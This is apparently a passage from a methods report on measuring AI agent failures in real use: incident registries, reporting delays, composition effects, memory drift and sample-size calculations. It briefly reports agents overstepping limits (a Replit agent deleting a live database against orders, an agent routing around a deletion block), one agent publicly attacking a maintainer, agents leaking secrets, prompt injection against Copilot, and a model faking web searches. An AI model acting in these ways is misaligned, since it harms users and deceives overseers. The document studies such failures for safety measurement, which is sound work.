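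The registry separates harm that occurred from harm that researchers showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The registry counts this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry counts this as a demonstration because no customer is known to have lost anything.

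Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This share depends on which sources contributed records, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures cause harm. One independent security research site supplied 75 of the records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without that site, the share is 31%. The ten largest sources supplied just over half of the records, and without them the share is 40%. If one researcher published another hundred demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if agents behaved no differently.

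The registry has other weaknesses. One person made or settled the original labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them, so nobody knows how often two people working independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, but they warn against using the records to estimate failure rates or rank vendors, even though those uses would have been more marketable.

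### Why 54% against 8% is not an effect of autonomy

Among the same 336 records, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved realised harm, compared with 8% of those about agents that needed a person's approval for important actions. This difference does not prove that approval prevents harm. The table shows how many records involved realised harm, grouped by how each event became public.

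| How the event became public | Approval required | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 1 of 1 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 1 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly | 0 of 13 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The gap comes almost entirely from the mix of record types. Disclosed flaws and demonstrations rarely involve harm, because researchers usually stop once they have shown that something is possible. They make up 23 of the 25 records for agents that needed approval, but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, which cover attacks and failures in real use, harm occurred in both of those for agents that needed approval and in 30 of the 33 for fully autonomous agents.

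If the records for agents that needed approval had the same mix as the others, and the share with harm in each row stayed the same, 56% of them would involve harm instead of 8%. Two cases from real use are far too few to make 56% a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows that the difference in mix alone could produce the whole gap. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment across the full registry and got 41% for agents that needed approval and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

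None of this shows that approval is useless, because nobody files a report when a developer refuses to let an agent delete a database. If an approval step prevented 99 accidents out of 100, the registry would contain only the remaining one, labelled as realised harm.

### Reporting delay

Counts for recent months are usually incomplete. Suppose an agent enters a system without permission in June, its developer finds out in August, and the developer tells the government in September. A summary of June's incidents published in July or August would leave this case out. Incident databases add a further delay, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues put at days to months.

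Reporting delays alone can create a false trend. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, of which 40 become public that month, 30 the next month and 30 the month after. At the end of September, a chart by date of incident will show 100 for July, 70 for August and 40 for September, which looks like a 60% fall even though the number of incidents has not changed. An analyst can avoid this mistake by allowing the same reporting time for each month, for example by counting only incidents that became public in the month they happened, which gives 40 every month.

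Sorting incidents by date of publication removes the false fall but can produce a false jump. A developer that searches a year of old logs after a scandal may disclose a dozen cases in one week. It is safest to record the dates of the event, its discovery and its publication. In the example above, the gap between the event in June and its discovery in August reflects how well the developer monitors its agent, and the gap between discovery and publication in September reflects how quickly it discloses what it finds. If a collection kept only the September date, readers might blame a version of the agent that did not exist in June.

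### What incident records can support

Incident records are strongest as proof that something happens. A genuine incident shows that some situation s arises in real work and that an agent can act badly in it, so p(s) and q(s) in the earlier formula for the rate of an event are both above zero. Laboratory tests can't establish that p(s) is above zero. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, an AI system that was blocked from deleting files deleted them another way, against its user's wishes. A tester can now recreate that situation to estimate q(s).

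One well-documented case is more useful for this purpose than hundreds of screenshots. The incident that scored 8 began when an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. A volunteer who maintains the library rejected the code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. He described the episode publicly, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for such behaviour, so readers have evidence from both sides. Most of the other incidents rest on one user's account, and screenshots can be faked.

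Records can also show how a failure happened. In the Replit case, the agent had been told to change nothing but still had the access it needed to delete the database. This suggests removing that access during a freeze, regardless of why the agent ignored its instructions. The reason is usually harder to establish. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the deletions in their data may have happened because agents misunderstood their instructions rather than because they were pursuing a hidden goal.

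A third use is to find gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that all involve an attacker hiding instructions in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which involved realised harm. A developer whose agent passed every InjecAgent case would still not know whether it might wipe a database when nobody was attacking it. However, the number of records shouldn't be used to decide which tests come first, because it partly reflects what people choose to publish.

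The absence of reports is much weaker evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no case of an AI system deliberately underperforming on a test, but that behaviour occurs in tests, so it would rarely appear in posts about everyday use. They also found no catastrophic incident, which is some reassurance about events that nobody could overlook, but very little about those that a user would miss.

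### Legal duties to report

A legal duty to report could make P higher and more stable, since publication would depend less on who happens to use X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give the EU AI Act's deadline for reporting serious incidents as 2 to 15 days. It is uncertain how many agents this will cover, because the Act's delayed high-risk duties may not apply to many of them. A deadline also can't shorten the time a company takes to discover an incident, and it doesn't provide a count of the sessions without one.

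The US federal order on crashes of automated cars, which is already in force, has the same gap, because it doesn't require mileage.

The researchers behind the Observatory want governments to make AI companies monitor and report serious incidents, according to Eastern Eye. If such a law raised the published share of serious incidents from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, the count would rise tenfold in the first year even if agents caused no more of them than before. Analysts would have to treat the law's start date as a break in the series. They could calculate rates after that only if companies also had to report each product's monthly number of sessions or tool calls, including for months without incidents.

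## Separating changes in agents from changes in versions, users and time

If companies reported the number of sessions along with incidents, analysts could calculate a monthly incident rate, but they would still have to find out why it changed. The agents may have begun to act differently, the vendor may have released a new version, different people may have started using the agents, or the same people may have given them different work.

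### Composition change

Suppose a coding agent has 1,000 experienced users, who let it act without any approval in 40% of their sessions, and 1,000 new users, who do so in 20%. If everyone runs the same number of sessions, the average is 30%. If 2,000 more new users then join and behave like the earlier ones, the average falls to 25%. Someone who saw only the two averages might wrongly conclude that people had come to trust the agent less. The fall comes from *composition change*, a shift in who uses agents, or what they use them for, that moves an average even though no group's behaviour has changed.

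The same shift can make the agent look safer. In the software firm's December log, the agent made 3 unwanted deletions per 1,000 sessions without approval and 0.33 per 1,000 with it. If the share of sessions run without approval fell from 30% to 25%, the overall rate would fall by 12%, from 1.13 to 1.00 per 1,000, even if the vendor had not changed the agent.

An analyst who knows the groups can separate the two kinds of change. Write w for a group's share of all sessions and r for the group's rate, with 1 and 2 for the earlier and later period. The overall rate is R = Σ w × r, and its change is

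R₂ − R₁ = Σ (w₂ − w₁) × (r₁ + r₂)/2 + Σ (r₂ − r₁) × (w₁ + w₂)/2.

The sum on the left is the part due to composition, and the sum on the right is the part due to changes within groups. In the approval example, the experienced users' share fell from 50% to 25%, which lowers the average by 10 points, and the newcomers' larger share raises it by 5. The right-hand sum is zero, so composition accounts for the whole 5-point fall. Without a log that records users' experience, we couldn't do this calculation, and the fall would look like a change in habits.

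The mix of work that agents do can change substantially. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. If the agent had made 0.4 unwanted deletions per 1,000 of those sessions and 1.6 per 1,000 of all others throughout, the overall rate would have risen from 1.20 to 1.37 per 1,000 with no change in the agent's behaviour on either kind of work.

Anthropic also had a model estimate what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% over the seven months. The estimates also rose within kinds of work, by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, which a changing mix of these kinds can't explain. But people who joined later may have brought more valuable building jobs, which would be a change in composition within a single category. Comparing only people who used Claude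 Code in both October and April would show how much of the rise this explains.

Job length can also change, and longer jobs give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a job with H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At r = 0.99, an agent completes 90% of ten-step jobs and 61% of fifty-step jobs. If a firm's developers moved from ten-step to fifty-step jobs over a year, failures would rise from 10% to 39% even though each step was as reliable as before.

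*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how the performance of nine models declined over the steps of a single task. Despite its title, it contains no evidence about agents that have been in use for months. In the most realistic task, the agent had to follow a chain of links and could see each link only after inspecting the one before. Qwen2.5-72B always reached the end of chains with two or four links, but reached the end of 16-link chains in only 13% of attempts. Task length clearly mattered, but the results are a poor guide to how much it matters for current agents, because the tasks were artificial and most of the models were old or small. The paper's projections also don't follow from its formula. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. Averaging over models of very different quality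 might explain the gap.

### Users with 750 sessions

The mix of users can also shape a curve that compares them by experience. Among Claude Code's newer users, about 20% of sessions ran without any approval, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Anthropic's curve includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it was published about five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These people may have differed from the average user from the start.

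Suppose that 80% of new users are casual. They skip approval in 15% of their sessions and give up on the agent before their hundredth session. The other 20% are professionals, who skip approval in 40% of sessions from their first day. No individual changes, but the average rises from 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to 40% among those with 750, because only professionals are left.

Following the same people would show whether this happened. Anthropic could take everyone who reached 750 sessions and compare each person's first 50 sessions with their latest 50. In the invented example, both figures would be 40%. If people do become more trusting, the early figure would be lower. Anthropic may already have the records to make this comparison.

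Even a clear rise within individuals could have more than one cause. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and Anthropic notes that some users may be adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. The professionals' first sessions took place in the autumn and their latest ones in the winter, often with a newer version of the agent, so a rise could reflect experience, the date or the version.

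### Version age, calendar date and release date

The problem is stricter for versions, because a version's age always equals the calendar date minus its release date. Demographers have the same problem with people, whose age equals the current year minus their birth year, and call it the *age-period-cohort* problem. For an agent, the period is the calendar date, and the cohort is all versions released in the same month.

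Suppose a vendor releases a new version every month, and a firm records the share of jobs that each version gets wrong.

| Version | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released in January | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Released in February | | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Released in March | | | 5.0% | 5.1% |

One explanation is that every version starts at 5.0% and gets worse by 0.1 percentage points per month of age, perhaps because the vendor quietly gives older versions less computing power.

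Harder jobs explain the table equally well. In this explanation, developers set harder jobs as the year goes on, which adds 0.1 points per calendar month for every version, while each monthly release is 0.1 points better than the last. The March version is 0.2 points better than the January version, but harder jobs have added 0.2 points by March, so both versions start at 5.0%.

The two explanations predict the same figure in every cell, and would for any later month. But ageing would mean that the vendor has made no progress since January, while harder jobs would mean that it improves its agent every month.

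The algebra shows why a larger sample doesn't help. Let t be the calendar month, c the month of release and a = t − c the version's age, and suppose the error rate is

y = y₀ + αa + βt + γc.

Adding any number d to α and γ and subtracting it from β changes the prediction by d × (a − t + c), which is zero because a = t − c. So if one set of values fits the data, infinitely many others fit equally well. For example, the ageing explanation has α = 0.1, β = 0 and γ = 0. Setting d = −0.1 gives α = 0, β = 0.1 and γ = −0.1, which is the explanation based on harder jobs.

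The data do establish two combinations of these numbers. One is α + β, which is how fast a version's error rate changes while it is in use. The other is γ − α, which is the difference in error rate on any given date between versions released a month apart. Running the January and March versions side by side in April measures only γ − α. The March version would do better, but the test can't show whether that is because it is a better product or because it has been in use for less time.

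Only steady trends are ambiguous in this way. If the error rate of every version jumped by 0.5 points in March and stayed at the new level, the cause was probably something that happened in March, such as a change to the firm's permissions. A steady trend in age or release date can't produce a jump in the same month for all versions.

To choose between the two explanations, the firm needs information that isn't in the table, though sometimes an assumption is enough. If the firm runs the model on its own machines and has checked that none of the files changed, it might assume that versions don't age (α = 0). Under that assumption, the monthly rise must come from the calendar date, and newer releases must be better. But the assumption can fail, because an unchanged model's knowledge of other software goes out of date.

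The firm could also measure the suspected cause directly by recording how difficult each job is. If the error rate stays flat among equally difficult jobs, harder work explains the rise. This conclusion is only as reliable as the measure of difficulty.

A replay is more convincing. The firm saves January's jobs and files, and in April it runs the January and March versions on them. If jobs have become harder, the January version should still get 5.0% wrong and the March version 4.8%, because both are doing January's easier jobs. If the vendor has been cutting computing power, the figures should be 5.3% and 5.1%. The replay is possible only if the vendor keeps old versions available and the firm saves the jobs before it knows it will need them.

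### Repeated fixed probes

Researchers can also run such a replay on a schedule. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, Metaxa and Engler (2026) propose daily or weekly tests of this kind for what language models tell people about politics. They point out that nobody can later find out how a model would have answered a question that it wasn't asked at the time. Developers may also change a model without announcing it, for example by training it further or rewriting its standing instructions.

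Metaxa and Engler's project AI Watchman sends the same queries on hundreds of topics to language models every week. In August 2025, its results suggested that GPT-4.1 had become much more likely to refuse requests about Israel. A month later, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose, then returned to their earlier level within a week. Metaxa and Engler call these results preliminary. They suggest that company policy might explain such changes but say they can't prove this with their data.

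Random variation is a serious problem for probes of this kind, because a model may refuse a request once and accept it a minute later. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. If a model refuses half the time, 20 repeats give a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so only a large shift would be detectable on a single prompt. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the margin to about 2 points. Watching many topics also produces false alarms. With 300 topics and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 15 topics would appear to change each week even if the model stayed the same. A one-week rise on one topic is therefore weak evidence of a real change unless the rise is very large.

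This method predates today's agents. In 2023, researchers reported that ChatGPT's performance had drifted over time. Metaxa and Engler, who date the analysis to 2024, say it found that ChatGPT had become substantially worse at some tasks, including coding and solving math problems. They also say research on this drift helped persuade companies to disclose changes to their models.

To probe the coding agent, the firm might recreate the same project every week, with the same permissions and request and a locked folder in the way, then run the agent on it many times and count the unwanted deletions. This measures q(s) in the earlier formula, the chance of a deletion once the situation has arisen. If the vendor changed how the agent behaves in this situation without announcing it, the firm would detect the change with enough runs, though it might not learn whether the change was in the model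 or the software around it.

A fixed probe can't detect a change in p(s), the share of sessions in which the situation arises. If locked folders blocked the agent ten times as often, the resulting deletions would also rise tenfold, but the probe would show no change. The firm would have to detect the increase from its usage log.

Probes can also miss changes that affect only some users. Metaxa and Engler note that many products now remember information about each person, and that the same model can perform differently across products because of the filters and other software around it. Researchers who send a weekly test directly to the model from a blank account may learn little about an agent with a year of memories inside a commercial product. A vendor could also train its agent on published probes, so researchers would need to keep some private.

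### Drift through accumulated memory

An agent that keeps notes between sessions can change even if the vendor never updates it. To study this, researchers have to separate the effect of memory from changes in the work. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is difficult, using one employee's mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. As an email agent with memory worked through 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001, its violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated. Violations also accumulated for an agent without memory. Enron's emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive over that period, and a running total cannot fall.

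Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore saved a copy of an agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests. The agent could not save anything during these tests, so one request could not influence the next. They also ran every request without memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had stored. One such violation would be an assistant at a medical practice answering one patient's question with details from another's record.

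One study tested eight memory designs in two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. Violations generally became more common as memory grew. The rate reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that search widely through old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favours recent material. Shuffling the interactions weakened the trend for some designs but did not remove it, so the amount of stored material probably mattered more than its order.

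These rates don't show how often real assistants leak information, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues drew the 40 requests from ones that had already caused at least one design to fail in a pilot run. This choice might also have favoured a rising trend if the pilot used long memories, but a random set of requests gave lower rates that rose in the same way. Individual points on the curves are also imprecise, since with 40 requests a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

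The trend also appeared in agents closer to those on Moltbook. Al-Tawaha and colleagues added up to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of harmless notes to the memory of agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. They then gave each agent 20 routine programming tasks and checked whether it exposed planted passwords and keys. Agents exposed these secrets more often as more notes were added, in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. GPT-5.4's rate reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of 20 tasks) and 30% on SecLaw (six of 20), a difference that chance could easily produce. The rise across all seven combinations is more persuasive than any single rate.

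In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) studied what agents forget by running ten memory systems through simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions. They kept the underlying model the same, except in tests where they deliberately replaced it. Systems that rewrote their notes to stay within a size limit tended to lose facts, while those that kept everything often returned the wrong item because similar entries had piled up. In a basic system that searches its stored text, accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50.

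With GPT-4o mini, the basic system rarely admitted that it didn't know, although the test's instructions discouraged it from declining to answer. Instead, it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. A user may not notice a plausible wrong value, so counts of reported incidents would probably miss much of this kind of decline.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model at session 30 of 50 and compared that run with an otherwise identical one that kept the old model. In systems that search stored text, the replacement changed almost nothing. In systems where the model rewrites its own notes, its effect ranged from cutting the share of facts lost by 21 percentage points to raising it by 64. A model that was stronger overall could still lose more facts when it took over another model's notes.

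An update may therefore affect copies differently, depending on the memory each copy has and how it maintains that memory. The equation in the previous example is too simple for such agents because it adds the effects of age and version as if neither altered the other. The software firm would need to record each copy's memory design and size at every update.

These experiments measured time in simulated sessions, so they don't show how fast an agent changes per month in an office. The firm could find out by saving each copy's memory once a month and running the same probes with each saved memory. Repeating the probes with an empty memory would show whether any decline came from the memory or from a change by the vendor. The saved memories would contain private information, so the firm would have to protect them as carefully as its other records.

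### Findings that outlast a version

Versions may change too quickly for a long study to be useful. Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would typically change about seven times during a year-long study.

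This figure overstates how often a given user's agent changes. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, and a model can remain in wide use long after it loses first place. A single developer's release dates are more relevant to the software firm. According to Epoch AI's data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and five successors by 28 May 2026. A firm that always used the newest Opus model would have switched five times in about a year, or every 11 weeks on average.

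Critics of long studies can argue that the findings are out of date before the follow-up ends. If a firm changes versions of its agent about every 11 weeks, enrols its developers in January and publishes in December, most of its data will describe versions it no longer uses. It will also have only about 11 weeks of records for each version, perhaps too few to measure a rare failure. A series of short studies might be more useful.

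Some quantities may persist from one version to the next. A new version directly changes q(s), the agent's response to a situation, but it doesn't change which of a firm's folders are locked or how messy its databases are. The firm's earlier estimates of how often its work produces these situations may therefore still hold. But people give a more capable agent different work, which can change these frequencies. The fall in bug-fixing sessions shows how fast the mix of work can change.

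Some evidence suggests that comparisons between groups stay accurate longer than absolute rates do. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic reports that this five-point gap stayed the same over seven months, although both groups' success rates rose. Anthropic released three new Opus models in that period. But the gap may reflect the users more than the agent, and a model determined both the users' occupations and whether their sessions succeeded.

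Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a result is more likely to persist after an update when it depends on a part of the agent that the update doesn't change. The basic search system had the same 37-point loss with GPT-4o mini as with the much newer GPT-6 Luna. The stored text and the search method were unchanged, and a better model can't use a passage that the search fails to find. But when the model managed its own notes, 76% of facts were missing at the end with GPT-4o mini and only 9% with GPT-6 Luna. A firm that had measured forgetting with the older model would have had to measure it again with the newer one.

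An effect may also keep the same direction across models while its size changes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that more memory led all four models they tested to expose more passwords and keys, but the increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5. It would be reasonable to expect a new model to expose more as its memory grows, but not to assume that the rate will be the same.

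The studies of agents with memory were simulations, and the one field result covers seven months of one product, so it isn't yet clear which findings about agents in real use will last. The software firm could test this by estimating each quantity separately for every version it uses. If the deletion rate varies widely between versions but skipping approval multiplies it by roughly the same factor in each, the firm can discard the old rates and keep the multiplier as a provisional estimate for the next version. Five versions would be limited evidence, and a redesigned agent could break the pattern, so the firm would have to recheck the multiplier after each update.

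## Calculating how much observation is enough

The software firm has a limited number of sessions in which to recheck its estimates after each update. At December's pace of 12,000 sessions a month, it would record about 30,000 in the 11 weeks before it switches versions again. The firm can calculate before it collects any data which questions that many sessions could answer and which would need far more.

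### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that the agent exposed no passwords in those 30,000 sessions. The firm can't conclude that it never will, but it can calculate the highest rate of exposure that is still compatible with the record. If each session has a probability p of exposing a password, independently of the others, the chance that n sessions in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

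(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged doctors to remember it whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero. For the firm, the limit is 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The approximation works for samples larger than about 30. For smaller ones, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For example, if none of seven patients loses any hearing on a new treatment, doctors can be 90% confident that the true rate of hearing loss is below 31%.

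A low limit on the failure rate can still allow many failures in a popular product. Seeing no failures in 100,000 sessions puts the rate below about 3 per 100,000. If customers run 10 million sessions a day, that still allows about 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. More generally, a record with no failures is compatible with an average of three failures over the next equal number of sessions, so it offers little reassurance to a company about to increase use a hundredfold.

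The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an event. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If the firm's software catches only half of all exposed passwords, the limit doubles, and 100,000 apparently clean sessions are consistent with up to 600 events a day. The absence of public incident reports is even weaker evidence that events are rare.

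### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. It estimates how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

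That is the easiest case. If the cars kill people at about the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 11 billion miles, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. More common outcomes need much less driving. For example, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

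Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving them before sale. Commercial use has since supplied mileage that test fleets couldn't, and Waymo alone had passed 220 million miles by March 2026. Agents accumulate exposure even faster, since a product with 10 million sessions a day reaches 275 million in four weeks. Collecting enough sessions is therefore often easier than finding the relevant events or deciding what the sessions represent.

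The calculation uses a car's mileage and leaves out everything else known about the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that nobody builds a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. The contributor thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

The firm could apply the same reasoning to passwords. Suppose its engineers are 90% sure that a permission setting makes exposure impossible, and think that if they are wrong, passwords will be exposed in 1 in 10,000 sessions. After 30,000 clean sessions, they can be more than 99% sure that the setting works. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 95%. The same contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

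### Detecting a doubled rate

Comparing two rates takes more data than putting a limit on one. Suppose the firm wants to know whether a new version deletes unwanted files twice as often as the old one. It runs equal numbers of sessions on each and expects a deletions from the old version and 2a from the new. The random error in the logarithm of the ratio between two counts is about √(1/a + 1/2a). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which statisticians call 80% *power*, the logarithm of the true ratio must be 2.8 times this error:

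ln 2 = 2.8 × √(1.5/a), so a ≈ 24.5.

The firm therefore needs about 25 deletions in one group and 49 in the other. The number of sessions needed to collect them depends on the old version's deletion rate.

| True increase | Events needed (old, new) | Sessions per group at 1 event per 1,000 | Sessions per group at 1 event per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as high | 9, 26 | 9,000 | 0.9 million |
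| Twice as high | 25, 49 | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| 50% higher | 80, 119 | 80,000 | 8 million |
| 20% higher | 433, 520 | 433,000 | 43 million |

With 30,000 sessions per version, the firm could probably detect a doubling in its deletion rate from 1 to 2 per 1,000, but would often miss a 50% rise. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions, it would need 17 years on each version to detect a doubling. A developer with 10 million sessions a day could collect the same amount of data in half a day, if it could recognise the failures.

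### Why sessions are not independent

These figures assume that each session is separate evidence, an assumption that can fail badly, as it did in the firm's own log. In December, the old version's deletion rate was four times the new one's, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 13 if the 12 deletions were independent. But all 12 came from copies run by the same two developers. If those two did most of their clearing-out before the 11 December update, the old version would look worse even if both versions behaved identically.

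Sessions from one user resemble each other because the user brings the same folders, habits and permissions to each. The *design effect* measures how much this increases the amount of data needed. If every user contributes m sessions, and ρ is the correlation between two sessions of the same user, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If each user contributes 100 sessions and the correlation between sessions from the same user is 0.05, the design effect, the factor by which this correlation increases the required sample size, is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Detecting a doubling from 1 event per 100,000 sessions would then take about 15 million sessions per group instead of 2.5 million.

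Collecting more sessions from the same users adds little information. At this correlation, 100 sessions from one user are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and even 1,000 would be equivalent to fewer than 20. The 15 million sessions should therefore come from about 150,000 users in each group. Correlation also weakens the upper limit that a clean record places on the event rate. If 1,000 users ran the 100,000 clean sessions, the rate could be as high as about 18 per 100,000, or 1,800 events a day in the popular product.

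A correlation of 0.05 sounds small but implies strong clustering when events are rare. A user who has had one event would have about a 5% chance of another in each session, 5,000 times the average rate. That is plausible for a fault that one user's unusual folders trigger repeatedly, but not for one that occurs at random. The firm should estimate the correlation from its log. Until it can, it is safer to count affected users as well as events.

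### How many models are there?

Correlation is a more serious problem for claims about models in general, because all agents built on one model share its faults. Suppose five separately developed models make 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 5.5 unwanted deletions per 1,000 sessions, and researchers have logged enough sessions to know each rate exactly. The average is 2 per 1,000. As an estimate of the average for all models of this kind, it has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5, so the data barely narrow down the true figure.

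The formula for the standard error shows why more sessions can't help. With K models and n sessions from each, it is

√(σ²/K + τ²/(K × n)),

where σ is the spread of true rates between models and τ is the random variation between sessions. Increasing n shrinks only the second term. The first shrinks only when researchers add models.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four related models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. This is a very large sample for claims about those models, but for claims about language models in general it amounts to at most four observations, and probably not much more than one, since one company built all four in similar ways. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested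 15 models from four developers on only 10,000 prompts each. This much smaller sample is better evidence about models in general, although an OpenAI model judged the answers.

Carter and Woolson's exact formula applies to models as well as patients. If researchers find that none of four independent models has some fault, up to 53% of comparable models could still have it. If they tested 15 models and all were independent, the limit would be 18%. But models from one developer share methods and data, so the true number of independent models among the 15 is somewhere between four and 15. Even separate developers may train on much of the same text, which would reduce the number further.

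The same reasoning applies to societies and markets. Moltbook produced millions of comments, but it was one forum with one set of instructions. To learn how often agents answer one another on forums in general, researchers would need several forums that developed separately. Likewise, 50 million purchases by shopping agents in one online marketplace would show in detail what happened there, but if the agents reacted to one another's prices, the whole marketplace would be a single case. Researchers would then learn more about marketplaces in general from a second marketplace than from another 50 million purchases in the first.

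A firm that wants to know only whether its own agent is safe on its own work can ignore this limit.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some methods get more information from each test than whether a failure occurred. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produced a safe answer once may still have a 1% chance of producing a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for every request in a small test, then measures how it grows among the riskiest requests as the sample gets larger.

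If p is the chance that the riskiest request in a sample gets a dangerous answer, extreme value theory suggests that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.1% for the riskiest of 100 requests and 1% for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 3.1 and then 2.05, which makes p about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

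Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000 requests. For requests about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to decide whether a risk deserves more work, but far too rough to detect a doubling of the risk. The forecasts depend on the ten highest values in the test, so one unusual request can shift them a lot.

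The evidence also comes from a narrow setting. The experiment used only Claude models from 2024, and the same automatic generator produced the requests in both the small and large samples. Real attackers change their requests when one fails, and ordinary users bring new tasks. The experiment did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when requests change in these ways.

### Replaying past conversations

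Williams and colleagues study ordinary use more directly. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. In the terms used earlier, the past conversations give p(s), the frequency of each situation, and the new model's replies give q(s), its behaviour in each situation.

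The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of the 13. Across all categories and three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would correlate strongly with the actual rates, however, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every release.

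A stricter test compares the replay with simply reusing the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. It also greatly underestimated how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was about 21 times higher, at 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

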